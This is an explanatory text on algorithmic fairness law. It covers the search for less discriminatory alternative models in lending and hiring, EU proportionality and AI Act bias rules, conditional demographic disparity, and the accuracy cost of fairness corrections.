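Random retraining can turn up a better model, but it cannot prove that none exists. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, designed a search that can sometimes do both. It looks for the model *f* that has the smallest disparity while keeping

FNR(*f*) ≤ FNR₀ + ε and FPR(*f*) ≤ FPR₀ + ε

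FNR is the false-negative rate, the share of good borrowers the model rejects, and FPR is the false-positive rate. FNR₀ and FPR₀ are the baseline's rates, and ε is the tolerance.

They limit both rates instead of accuracy because the two kinds of mistake cost a lender different amounts. If a lender loses *L* on a default and earns *R* on a repaid loan, it should approve applicants whose probability of repaying is at least *L*/(*L* + *R*). When a default costs three times what a repaid loan earns, this threshold is 75%. A model could match the baseline's accuracy and still lose money by approving more defaulters. If the test allowed no tolerance, the alternative screener in the running example would narrowly fail it, because it selects 165 unqualified people and the original selects 160.

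The search covers linear models, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a cut-off. It counts mistakes exactly instead of using the smooth approximations that many training methods rely on. A solver rules out whole groups of models at a time, tracking the smallest disparity it has found and a lower bound on the disparity of any linear model. When the two are equal, the solver has found the least discriminatory linear model for that data. If the lower bound is close to the baseline's disparity, the lender has evidence that no linear alternative would help much, although a different type of model or different inputs still might.

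Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits, combining three consumer-finance datasets, two types of baseline model and three lending scenarios. They measured the gap in false-negative rates between men and women in two datasets, and between people with short and long credit files in the third. With a limit of one hour per audit, the solver found a model with a smaller gap than the baseline every time and proved its answer optimal in 14 audits. In one audit of home-equity loans, the gap fell from 13.9 percentage points to 3.3.

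The results on fresh data are much weaker when error rates are considered along with disparity. Gillis and colleagues report that the reduction in disparity held up in 15 of the 18 audits, as it did for the home-equity loans, where the gap fell from 10.2 points to 2.3. But their definition of an alternative also requires it to match the baseline on both error rates, and only two of the 18 models did so on fresh data when no tolerance was allowed.

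In one of the German credit audits, the alternative model seemed to reject no good borrowers and to approve slightly fewer defaulters than the baseline. On fresh data, however, it approved 62% of defaulters, compared with the baseline's 34%. The solver had about 200 records and 56 features, so it could fit chance patterns in those records. Gillis and colleagues sensibly advise lenders to treat a discovered model as a reason to rebuild their own model, not as a replacement for it.

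### Comparing types of model

A firm with few resources could start by comparing a few standard model types. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, call this a horizontal search. The team, based mainly at the National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil-rights organisation, trained five types of model to predict loan denial, using US mortgage applications from 2021. The table gives the difference between Black and white applicants on two measures.

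| Type of model | Gap in false-positive rates, points | Gap in precision, points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 10 | 18 |
| Nearest neighbours | 4 | 19 |
| Decision tree | 17 | 14 |
| Naive Bayes | 5 | 18 |
| Random forest | 43 | 3 |

The choices of model type and measure both matter. The random forest has by far the largest gap in false-positive rates but the smallest gap in precision.

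These results do not identify a less discriminatory alternative in the legal sense, because Samad and colleagues did not specify how much performance loss would be acceptable. The random forest was the most accurate model, with a median accuracy just above 67%, and naive Bayes was the least accurate. In a simulation of a lender with $1 billion to lend, the random forest without race as an input produced the highest expected value but denied more Black applicants than the other models. Naive Bayes with race as an input denied the fewest Black applicants, but a lender that uses race as an input risks a disparate treatment claim.

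The labels are a larger problem because the public mortgage data do not record who repaid. The team assumed that every approved applicant would have repaid and every rejected one would have defaulted. "Accuracy" therefore means agreement with past lenders, whose decisions may have been biased. The study is more useful as a demonstration of a low-effort first step than as evidence about which model is fairest.

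### Why past data cannot settle the matter

Laufer and colleagues prove that overfitting would be a problem in court even with large datasets. Suppose a judge measured accuracy on the firm's old, labeled records and disparity on the people who applied after the firm began using the model. As long as no two people have identical records, a plaintiff could propose a rule that selects everyone in the old records who turned out well and every new applicant. The rule would have perfect accuracy and zero disparity by these measures, but it would be useless to the employer.

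No court would accept that rule, but no clear line separates it from a very flexible model that memorizes its data. Developers avoid the problem by testing on records held back from training, but once a case reaches court, both sides may have seen all the records.

Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory alternative by how one could reasonably expect it to perform on new applicants. Its projected accuracy must be at least as high as the original's, and its projected disparity must be significantly lower. Comparing two models of the same type on the same data is usually fair. But if a plaintiff proposes a complex neural network as an alternative to a simple formula, the court should ask whether the network's advantage would hold for new applicants.

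The choice of data also affects whether a firm is held liable. Suppose a firm picks one of two models that look identical before deployment, and later learns that the other would have had a smaller disparity among the people who applied. A plaintiff who can use the later data will win, although the firm could not have known which model was better. Laufer and colleagues would judge a firm's past conduct only on the data it had at the time. They consider all the data more informative for deciding what the firm should do next, but leave it to courts to resolve the tension.

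### What counts as equally good

Courts have not settled how effective an alternative must be compared with the original. Black and colleagues found employment rulings that require an alternative to be "equally effective" or "equally valid", while the EEOC has suggested "comparably effective". The Department of Housing and Urban Development, which enforces the law against housing discrimination, rejected "equally effective" as too strict for housing.

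Disagreement over what counts as equal performance can block a search that otherwise succeeds, as it did at Upstart, a US company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers. Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model, and the monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white applicants. The monitor then tried every subset of the model's inputs and adjusted the training settings. It argued that any model within the margin of uncertainty of Upstart's own performance measure served the company equally well, and by that standard it found several less discriminatory alternatives. Upstart replied that the monitor's approach "would unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models" and declined to adopt it.

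Both positions have weaknesses. Statistical uncertainty is greatest when data are scarce, so the monitor's standard could require lenders with the least data to accept the largest losses in performance. Small losses can also accumulate. If a lender replaces its model every year and each replacement may be 1% worse than the last, its model could be nearly 5% worse after five years, unless the lender keeps comparing new models with the original. But if any measurable loss rules out an alternative, a firm can defeat almost every challenge by adding requirements until only its own model meets them. Black and colleagues would require the firm to justify its definition of performance as part of the business-necessity defence.

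### The case for a duty to search

Plaintiffs rarely have the data, software or money to search for a less discriminatory model, but developers already build and compare many versions to improve accuracy. Measuring disparity at the same time would add little work. Black and colleagues therefore argue that employers, lenders and landlords should have a legal duty to make a reasonable search before they use a model with a disparate impact.

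Their legal argument depends on the word "necessity". They say a firm can hardly call its model necessary if an equally accurate and less discriminatory one was available with reasonable effort. They would make the search part of the second step, where the firm has to justify its practice. If the firm showed it had searched properly, the plaintiff could still win at the third step by producing an alternative the firm had missed.

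Some precedent supports making employers responsible for ruling out less discriminatory alternatives. Soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court held in *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* that an employer had to show there was no acceptable alternative, and other courts followed. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court described alternatives as something for the plaintiff to prove. But the 1978 Uniform Guidelines still expected employers to look for alternatives when they validated a test, and an appeals court in 2006 treated alternatives as part of the employer's burden.

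The practical argument is stronger than the legal one. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly requires the plaintiff to demonstrate an alternative. It defines that concept by the law "as it existed on June 4, 1989", the day before the *Wards Cove* decision, when the courts had not yet settled the law. The housing department's 2013 rule also put the burden on plaintiffs, so that neither side would have to prove a negative. The EEOC's plan to rescind the Guidelines would remove another basis for the legal argument.

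Under the proposed duty, a firm would have to collect or infer applicants' protected attributes, test its model before and after deployment, search for alternatives, and have a process for adopting them. It would also have to record why it stopped searching. Black and colleagues say the monitor took most of two years to find alternatives for Upstart, which changed its model before the monitor could recommend one. They think Upstart itself would probably have found an alternative faster and more cheaply. That seems likely, but a duty to search would not have settled the dispute over accuracy.

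The law is also vague about how much a firm must spend. The *Lorillard* court held that avoiding administrative expense does not justify discrimination, while other courts have rejected alternatives that cost too much. Black and colleagues propose that firms make any change that pays for itself, use methods that independent research has shown to work, and spend more when the disparity is larger. Under their proposal, a firm could not cite money already spent on the discriminatory model as a reason to keep it.

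Some changes that reduce disparate impact take very little effort. In one study of US tax audits, researchers did this without collecting new data, by training the model to predict how much money an audit would recover instead of whether the taxpayer had cheated.

### How far a search could reduce disparity

A firm might reply that unequal base rates make some disparity unavoidable. Laufer and colleagues calculated when this is true. Their measure of utility is TPR − λ × FPR, where λ is the weight on false positives and both rates cover the two groups together. A model with no gap in selection rates can match the firm's utility if that utility is no higher than

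U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (p₁ − p₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, p₁ and p₂ are their base rates (with p₁ > p₂), and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of qualified and unqualified people.

In the running example, with λ = 1, the threshold is 1 − 0.83 × 0.2, or 0.83. The employer's screener has a utility of 0.80 − 0.13 = 0.67, well below the threshold. To reach it, a rule would select all 800 qualified applicants plus 200 unqualified applicants from B, for a total of 500 from each group, and would be right 90% of the time.

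An employer whose screener is 84% accurate therefore can't blame its disparity on base rates alone. But the rule that reaches the threshold depends on already knowing who is qualified, so the theorem doesn't show that anyone could build a fairer model from the information in an application.

The firm might also argue that the search is too hard. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether a less discriminatory model with equal utility exists is NP-complete, so no known method is always fast on large cases. But they also give an efficient method for getting as close as one likes to the least discriminatory model. If the law ignores trivial improvements, the firm can't defend itself by showing that the very best model is hard to find.

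Both results assume that the firm knows the true chance that each type of applicant is qualified. Firms have only samples, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a statistical test that allows for limited data when assessing whether any alternative exists.

### When to stop

Critics in the lending industry have objected that a duty to search has no obvious end, since one more model might always be better. Hays and colleagues answer with a rule for random retraining. After training *t* models that all perform well enough, the developer stops if

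u × p̄ₜ < γ, where p̄ₜ = 1 − [(t − 1)/δ + 1]^(−1/(t − 1)) for t > 1

Here u is the smallest gap in selection rates found so far, and p̄ₜ is an upper limit on the chance that the next model will have a smaller one. The developer chooses δ, the risk that this limit is wrong at some point in the search, and γ, the smallest expected improvement that would justify training another model. Multiplying p̄ₜ by u assumes that any better model would have no gap at all, which is the most favourable case for continuing.

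Suppose the smallest gap stays at 10 points, δ is 5%, and the developer will continue only if the expected gain is at least one point per model.

| Models trained | Limit on the chance of improvement | Limit on the expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 44% | 4.4 points |
| 30 | 20% | 2.0 points |
| 50 | 13% | 1.3 points |
| 69 | 10.1% | 1.01 points |
| 70 | 9.9% | 0.99 points |

The developer can stop after 70 models and show the calculation to a court. The rule is cautious, since on average the 71st model would have only a one in 71 chance (1.4%) of setting a new record. The limit is much higher because it has to remain valid even if the developer checks after every model. A developer willing to assume that fairer models are at least as rare as less fair ones can halve the expected gain and stop after 30 models.

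In the experiments on samples of 3,000 records, the true gain from one more model fell to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, and sometimes after fewer than 10. The rule usually stopped tens of models later than it would have with perfect information. Lenders often have hundreds of thousands of records, and Hays and colleagues expect retraining to produce less variation with that much data.

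The result depends heavily on γ, the cost of training a model divided by the value of removing the disparity. The paper's models cost about $0.00004 each to train. A firm that stopped searching when it expected another model to narrow the gap by one point would be valuing that reduction at $0.00004. Continuing until the limit on the expected gain fell to a tenth of a point would take just under 1,000 models and cost about $0.04 in total. Real models cost more to build and check, but a court could use the same arithmetic to see how much a firm had been willing to spend to narrow the gap.

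The rule limits the benefit of further searching, but it doesn't guarantee that the winning model's gap is as small as it looks, so the developer still needs to check that model on fresh data. The rule relies on measured gaps, and Hays and colleagues have to assume that chance makes later winners' gaps look too small by at least as much as it does for earlier winners. The guarantee also covers only the training process that the developer repeated. A firm that retrained one model a million times would learn almost nothing about how models with different inputs would perform, and Hays and colleagues suggest that a regulator might reasonably say the firm had searched in the wrong place.

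## Proportionality in European law as a test for models

Under the EU equality directives, a practice that disadvantages a protected group must be proportionate, meaning that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The organisation has to show that its practice was necessary, which is hard if another practice would have served the same aim with less harm. In a US disparate-impact case, by contrast, the complainant has to produce the less discriminatory alternative.

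### Which practices need a justification

The Court of Justice of the European Union, which tells national courts how to interpret EU law, introduced the concept of indirect discrimination in *Bilka-Kaufhaus*. An employer had excluded part-time workers from its pension scheme. The rule did not mention sex, but it could discriminate against women if far more women than men worked part-time. EU anti-discrimination directives now cover any "provision, criterion or practice" with this kind of effect, including a classifier's decision rule.

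A court must also decide that the discrimination is indirect. Direct discrimination is lawful only under narrow exceptions, so a model's accuracy is no defence to it. As Weerts and colleagues explain, a model can discriminate directly without using a protected attribute if it uses a proxy that is "inseparably linked" to one. The Court treated pregnancy as such a proxy for sex in *Dekker*, but in *Jyske Finans* it refused to treat country of birth as such a proxy for ethnic origin. Weerts and colleagues consider a recruitment model that marked down applicants who had attended all-women's colleges. Amazon developed the model but says it never used it. An auditor could measure how well attendance at such a college predicts sex, but the Court has not said how strong the link has to be.

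Sometimes it is unclear whether a protected attribute is involved. In *Slagelse*, Danish tenants challenged the termination of their leases in areas the government had marked for transformation. According to EU Law Analysis (2026), a Danish court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether "non-Western immigrants and their descendants" is a category of ethnic origin, and whether the legislation discriminated directly or indirectly. The Court's *Monthly Case-Law Digest December 2025* (2026) lists the Grand Chamber's judgment of 18 December under discrimination by race or ethnic origin. A lender whose model used applicants' region of origin would face the same two questions and could not answer them by testing the model.

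EU law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule for deciding when a disadvantage is large enough to suggest indirect discrimination. In *Seymour-Smith*, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women had worked long enough to claim for unfair dismissal, and the Court thought that, on its face, the gap was too small. The impact ratio was 0.89, so the four-fifths rule would have led to the same result, but the Court did not apply a fixed ratio.

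The Court said in that case that the best approach is to compare the proportions of men and women who meet a rule and who fail it, but it has often looked only at the people who fail. In *Gerster*, it relied on the fact that women made up 87% of part-time staff in the Bavarian civil service, without looking at the full-time staff. Wachter and colleagues show in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* how this can fail minorities. They imagine a company with 100 white and ten Black employees that disadvantages all ten of the Black employees. If a court asks only whether most of the disadvantaged people are Black, the company can pass that test by disadvantaging ten white employees too. Comparing rates would show that the practice disadvantaged 100% of Black employees and 10% of white ones.

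An auditor's data may also fail to identify everyone the law protects. Mondaq's *The European Court of Justice extends protection against discrimination by association* describes a station operator at an Italian metro company who asked for fixed morning shifts to look after her severely disabled son. The Court held that the ban on indirect discrimination can protect an employee because of someone else's disability. If an audit of a shift-planning program compared disabled with non-disabled staff, it would count her as non-disabled and overlook that the law can protect her.

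### The justification, step by step

Once the evidence makes discrimination likely, the burden of proof moves to the organisation. It can show that the disadvantage is unrelated to the protected attribute, or it can justify the practice. In *Bilka*, the Court required the employer's measures to meet a "real need" and to be appropriate and necessary for meeting it. Weerts and colleagues report that the outcome also depends on how serious the harm is and how legitimate the aim is, although the directives do not list a separate weighing of interests.

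| Step | What an auditor can measure | What a court has to judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimate aim | How closely the model's label tracks the stated aim, if independent data exist | Whether the organisation may pursue that aim |
| Suitability | How well the model predicts the label on fresh data | Whether the label is sound and the prediction good enough |
| Necessity | The performance and disparity of other models | How much performance or money the organisation must give up |
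| Weighing of interests | How many people gain or lose, and how much | Whether the benefit is worth the harm |

An organisation's stated aim may differ from what its model predicts. An employer might say that it wants productive workers when its model predicts supervisors' ratings. An auditor with separate production figures could check how closely the ratings agree with them. National courts, which have wide discretion, decide whether the employer has a real need to select on that basis.

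Suitability is the easiest step to measure. In the running example, 80% of the applicants the screener selects are qualified, compared with 40% if the employer picked at random, so the screener helps. But Weerts and colleagues warn that a good score on test data is weak evidence if the labels are biased, or if the applicants or the job have changed since the employer collected the data.

The necessity test corresponds to the search for a less discriminatory model. If that search produces an equally accurate screener that the employer could have used, the employer would find it hard to argue that the original was necessary.

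Sometimes a developer can find a less discriminatory alternative by changing one input, without training thousands of models. The Dutch tax administration used a risk model to select childcare benefit claims for closer checks, and one of its risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The government resigned in January 2021 over the false fraud accusations that followed. The country's data-protection authority noted that nationality alone could not show whether someone was entitled to the benefit. The administration could instead have used a factor that combined nationality with residence, so that a foreign parent living lawfully in the Netherlands would count the same as a Dutch one.

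The weighing of interests matters when the alternative is slightly less accurate. Suppose the fairest available screener made 322 mistakes instead of the original's 320 and had an impact ratio of 0.95. Strictly, the employer would need the original to make only 320 mistakes. A court could still decide that avoiding two mistakes in 2,000 decisions does not justify the original's large disparity.

A court may demand more justification for a practice that deepens an existing inequality. In *YS v NK*, a man challenged a cut to certain large pensions, arguing that it fell mainly on older men. Advocate General Kokott, who advised the Court on the case, reasoned that men held most of these pensions because they still earned more than women and held more of the senior posts. She concluded that the justification could be weaker because the cut did not make that inequality worse. Weerts and colleagues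 suggest that developers consider structural inequality in the same way. It would then matter which group a gap disadvantages, but none of the metrics in the toolkits measures whether society has held that group back.

In *Cresco*, a case about paid religious holidays, the Court held that an employer could not remove discrimination by taking the benefit away from the workers who had it. The employer had to extend the benefit to everyone, at least until the legislature changed the rules. The ruling counts against levelling down, such as passing the four-fifths rule by rejecting 125 more people from group A. The analogy with hiring is loose, though, because an employer can give every worker a holiday more easily than it can give every applicant a job.

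### Hacker's argument that accuracy is too easy a defence

*Teaching Fairness to Artificial Intelligence* (Hacker, 2018) argues that machine learning gives companies a "fast-track to justification" under this test. Finding good workers or reliable borrowers is a legitimate aim, and a trained model comes with figures showing that it predicts them. The rejected person must then prove the model wrong, usually without access to it.

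Most people would not get as far as disputing accuracy. In Hacker's example of personalised prices, a customer who sees one price does not know what other customers pay, and so cannot even show a disadvantage.

Accuracy on past records bears on suitability, but an organisation must also show that no less discriminatory model would do. Weerts and colleagues report that some scholars still expect most indirect discrimination by machine-learning systems to pass the Court's test. Those scholars may be right if judges accept a high accuracy figure without asking about alternatives.

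EU law gives some help to claimants who lack access to information. Wachter and colleagues report that a court may shift the burden of proof to an organisation that refuses to hand over relevant information. Claimants can also use research by others. A Dutch student complained that her university's exam software often failed to recognise her face, apparently because of her dark skin. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights put the burden of proof on the university, based on her experience and published studies of face recognition.

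Unlike that student, who could see the software fail, the parents in the childcare scandal could not see their risk scores. When they asked for their files, the administration sent them many pages of blacked-out text. The full scale of the affair emerged only after years of investigation. Hacker's argument about enforcement is therefore stronger than his argument about justification.

The proposed remedy is to enforce equality law with the tools of data-protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to process personal data fairly. If discrimination by a model counts as unfair processing, regulators can impose fines of up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover. They can also audit the model, which rejected applicants cannot do. Organisations that suspect a risk of bias would have to assess it before using the model.

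Under the other part of the proposal, developers would use fairness methods while they build a model. Hacker calls this "equal protection by design", after the GDPR's duty to design systems with privacy in mind. Regulators would check that developers had done so, and fewer people would need to sue.

*Algorithmic Discrimination under EU law* (Calvi, 2018) summarises a debate in Brussels at which Gloria González Fuster, a data-protection scholar, challenged the plan. She argued that fairness has its own meaning in the GDPR, since processing inaccurate data about someone may be unfair without being discriminatory. The GDPR's list of specially protected data also differs from equality law's list of protected attributes, and leaves out gender. Hacker replied that the two fields are linked closely enough to share concepts, and that the EU's data-protection authorities had already connected fairness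 with discrimination.

The Dutch authority later took much the approach Hacker had proposed, finding that the tax administration's use of nationality was discriminatory and therefore breached the GDPR's principle of fairness. The case shows that this approach can work, at least against a public body in a national scandal. Hacker acknowledged that the GDPR does not cover anonymous training data, a gap the case did not test.

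### A correction with a dial

Hacker also worked with Emil Wiedemann and Meike Zehlike to develop a fairness method that a decision-maker can adjust to the legal context. It adjusts a model's output scores in much the same way as the repair that Feldman and colleagues proposed for a model's inputs. The parameter θ controls how far each score moves towards the value at the same rank in a compromise distribution. At θ = 0 the scores don't change, and at θ = 1 every group has the same distribution.

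In the earlier bell-curve example, if the groups are equally large, the compromise distribution has an average of 57.5. With a cut-off of 60, the results are:

| θ | Average in A | Average in B | Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 | 55 | 50% | 31% | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 58.75 | 56.25 | 45% | 35% | 0.79 |
| 1 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 40% | 40% | 1.00 |

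At θ = 1, an applicant from B who scored 58 would move up to 60.5 and pass, while an applicant from A who scored 61 would drop to 58.5 and fail.

The setting is meant to reflect the user's beliefs about the data. Someone who trusts the scores would choose 0, someone who thinks the whole gap is an error would choose 1, and someone who thinks part of it is would choose a value in between. The method can also treat combinations of attributes, such as older women, as separate groups.

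The dial θ makes the choice more visible than a constraint inside a training program would, but it does not help anyone make that choice. A court applying the proportionality test cannot derive θ from the aim, the need or the harm, and two judges who agreed on all three might still set it differently. The employer would also have to know each applicant's group and adjust scores based on it, which raises the question of whether the correction is itself discriminatory.

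### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter and colleagues propose a measure that provides evidence for courts and does not change the model. It starts from the comparison that the Court favoured in *Seymour-Smith*. There is demographic disparity if the protected group's share of the people rejected (D) is greater than its share of the people accepted (A).

The conditional version makes the same comparison among people who share some relevant characteristic R, such as the department they applied to:

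D_R > A_R

To get one figure for the whole organisation, an auditor can average the differences, weighting each category by its number of applicants:

conditional disparity = Σ (n_R ÷ n) × (D_R − A_R)

Here n_R is the number of applicants in a category and n is the total. Suppose a university has two departments. Department 1 accepts 20% of its applicants, who are 80 women and 20 men. Department 2 accepts 60% of its applicants, who are 20 women and 80 men.

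| | Women accepted | Men accepted | Women's share of accepted (A) | Women's share of rejected (D) | D − A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Department 1 | 16 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Department 2 | 12 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| University | 28 of 100 | 52 of 100 | 35% | 60% | 25 points |

The university accepts 28% of women and 52% of men, an impact ratio of 0.54, so it fails the four-fifths rule. Yet each department accepts women and men at the same rate, so the conditional disparity is zero. The overall gap arises because most women applied to the department that rejects most applicants.

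The example simplifies a real case. The University of California, Berkeley, once admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied for graduate study. Wachter and colleagues use published figures for six of its departments, where women made up 32% of those admitted and 46% of those rejected. Adjusting for department changes these shares to 42% and 40%, a slight advantage for women.

Wachter and colleagues prefer these averages to significance tests because a judge can see from them how large a gap is. They also advise against searching every possible category for a disparity, since some will show one by chance.

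However, an average can hide a large gap in a single department. Berkeley's largest department in these figures admitted 82% of women and 62% of men, and a court that saw only the two-point average would not know this. Wachter and colleagues attribute such differences between departments to chance, but the z statistic for this one is above 4, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

### Who decides what to condition on

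The result depends on the choice of R. Suppose the university in the example accepted 40% of applicants in both departments. It would fill the same 80 places, but with 40 women and 40 men, and the impact ratio would be 1. The conditional disparity would be zero, as before. An auditor who conditions on department takes the number of places in each department as given, although the university may have chosen it. If the university has always given more funding to the subjects that men prefer, that is arguably the practice a court should examine.

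Conditioning on enough variables can excuse almost any disparity. Under the police height rule in *Kalliri*, men and women of the same height had equal chances, so an auditor who conditioned on height would find no disparity. Likewise, an auditor who conditions on all the inputs of a classifier will find no disparity if the classifier ignores the protected attribute and gives identical answers for identical inputs.

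Wachter and colleagues leave the courts to choose the conditions and decide how large a gap is acceptable. They do not want developers to settle either question by default, because developers have no democratic mandate. A firm that tests its model before launch still has to pick some conditions, so it is sensible to report the unconditional gap as well and to justify each condition as one would justify an input to the decision. Conditioning on a qualification the job requires is easy to defend, but conditioning on postcode would usually assume that postcode's effect as a proxy is legitimate.

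### The objection that law is not a decision tree

Weerts and colleagues argue that no single metric or threshold could establish compliance with EU law. In their view, non-discrimination law is more fluid than the tree of rules and exceptions that many people picture, which a programmer could in principle copy. It serves several purposes, including recognising past injustice, protecting dignity and sharing out opportunities, and these require different kinds of equality. Treating everyone alike is enough in some cases but perpetuates a disadvantage in others.

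Any claim about equality also requires a comparison, and the choice of comparison can decide the case. Suppose an employer bans visible religious symbols. If religious employees are compared with non-religious ones, not all of the religious employees are disadvantaged, because many wear no symbols. If employees whose faith requires particular clothing are compared with everyone else, the rule disadvantages only that identifiable group. The Court's judgments give little guidance on which comparison to prefer, and they are too few and varied to provide a formula.

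Wachter and colleagues had already accepted much of this, and they call the European approach "contextual equality". They still want a common measure, because without one a firm can try several tests and report the most flattering result. Claimants seldom have the means to produce rival statistics. If both sides began with the same figures, a judge would still be free to decide what those figures meant. Hacker similarly concedes that, even with technology, lawmakers must still choose between treating people alike and correcting for unequal starting points.

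Weerts and colleagues object to treating a metric as the verdict, while Wachter and colleagues offer theirs as evidence, so their positions are closer than they look. Their remaining disagreement is practical. Weerts and colleagues advise developers to ask why a given distribution of benefits is right and who should bear the burden of inequality, instead of what value a metric should have. That is good advice for designing a hiring process, but a developer who has followed it still has to choose a model, and a court may later disagree with the developer's reasons.

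### What the AI Act requires

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), adopted in 2024, places some duties on developers before anyone complains. It classes systems for recruitment and credit scoring, among others, as high-risk. The rules on bias are mainly in Article 10, which covers the data a provider, usually the developer, uses to train and test such a system.

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate any they find. The Act singles out systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, as when an employer retrains a hiring model on the people it selected. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete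 and free of errors, with attention to the groups on whom the system will be used.

These standards deal better with biased data than with accurate proxies. A supervisor's unfair rating is an error in the data, but a correct record of how far someone lives from work is not. The duty to look for biases that lead to unlawful discrimination could cover such a proxy, but a provider would first have to apply the proportionality test to decide whether its use was justified.

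Article 10 specifies no fairness metric and sets no limit on disparity. In *It's complicated*, Meding (2025) expects technical standards to supply some of the detail, and warns that providers can meanwhile choose whichever metric makes their system look fair. In a student thesis, *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, Deman (2026) argues that the Act regulates bias as a technical fault and leaves the legal question of discrimination to existing equality laws. This reading fits the text, and it means that a provider could comply fully with Article 10 and its customer could still lose a discrimination case.

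The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the standards were late, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Article 10 will apply to hiring and credit systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A vendor that launches a recruitment model in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged.

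### Using sensitive data to look for bias

To measure these disparities by ethnic origin, a developer has to know people's ethnic origin. The GDPR generally forbids organisations to process such data, along with data on health, religion and other sensitive matters. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act replaced an exception in Article 10 with a broader one in a new Article 4a. The new exception has been in force since 27 July 2026, well before the duty it supports takes effect, so that providers can prepare.

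A provider of a high-risk system may use sensitive data only where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, and only under these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access.
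- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes sooner.
- The provider records why it needed the data.

The old exception covered only providers of high-risk systems. The new one also covers organisations that use those systems, as well as providers and users of other AI, but it does not require them to look for bias. An employer can now check a vendor's model on its own applicants. The European Commission had proposed a looser test than strict necessity. The EU's data-protection bodies advised against this in January 2026, as the National Law Review reported. The legislators restored the stricter wording, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

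Two of the conditions make good auditing harder. The ban on access by other parties seems to stop a provider from giving the data to an independent auditor. Because the provider must also delete the data, it may have to collect new data to check the model again a year later, when the applicants have changed. Neither problem affects audits by sex or age, since the GDPR does not class these as sensitive data, although its ordinary rules still apply.

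The amended Act also eases the problem of access. Under Article 77, national equality bodies can obtain the documentation the Act requires through the authorities that supervise the AI market, which must request it from the provider or user if necessary. Only public bodies have this power, so a rejected applicant would have to persuade one of them to use it. Much of the documentation need not exist until December 2027.

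## What fairness interventions cost in accuracy

A court weighing a model's benefits against its harm needs to know how much accuracy a fairer model would lose. Small corrections usually reduce accuracy very little, because they change only the decisions based on the least certain predictions. As corrections get larger, the loss of accuracy grows faster than the size of the correction.

### The cost of moving a cut-off

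Suppose a model's scores are well calibrated, so that 40% of the applicants who score 0.4 are qualified. Selecting everyone who scores above 0.5 then gives the highest accuracy, because each of them is more likely than not to be qualified.

Now the employer lowers the cut-off for group B to *t*. The only decisions that change are those about people in B who score between *t* and 1/2. For someone with a score of *s*, the chance of a correct decision falls from 1 − *s* to *s*, a loss of 1 − 2*s*. Adding up these losses gives the cost as a share of all decisions about group B:

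cost = ∫ₜ^(1/2) (1 − 2s) f(s) ds ≈ f(1/2) × (1/2 − t)²

Here *f* is the density of scores in group B, meaning how concentrated applicants are around each score. The approximation treats *f* as constant between *t* and 1/2.

The distance is squared because a lower cut-off changes more decisions and also makes each new one worse. Selecting someone who scores 0.49 is almost a coin toss, while selecting someone who scores 0.30 is a mistake seven times in ten. If scores in B are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the density is 1 and the costs are:

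| Cut-off for B | Extra people selected, as a share of B | Accuracy lost in B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.45 | 5% | 0.25 points |
| 0.40 | 10% | 1 point |
| 0.30 | 20% | 4 points |

The running example fits this pattern if the 100 extra people from B have scores spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.5, so that 30 of them are qualified. Selecting the top 50 raises the impact ratio from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowers accuracy from 84% to 83.5%. Selecting the other 50 as well raises the ratio to 0.8 and lowers accuracy by another 1.5 percentage points.

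Splitting a correction between two groups also loses less accuracy than making it all in one. If the densities are equal, moving both groups' cut-offs half as far loses half as much accuracy in total as moving one group's cut-off the full distance. This is one reason programs built to preserve accuracy tend to level down.

The formula assumes that the employer started from the best cut-off and that the scores are calibrated in group B. If half the people in B who score 0.4 are qualified, lowering the group's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.4 raises accuracy.

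### An expensive correction: bail in Florida

The best-known evidence of a high cost comes from bail decisions. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) considers a court that wants to prevent violent crime without detaining people needlessly. Let *p* be the probability that a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and *c* the cost of detaining someone, measured in crimes prevented. The court gains by detaining a defendant only when *p* is greater than *c*, so the best unconstrained rule applies one cut-off to everyone. The paper proves that the best rule with equal detention rates or equal false-positive rates across races generally needs a different cut-off for each race.

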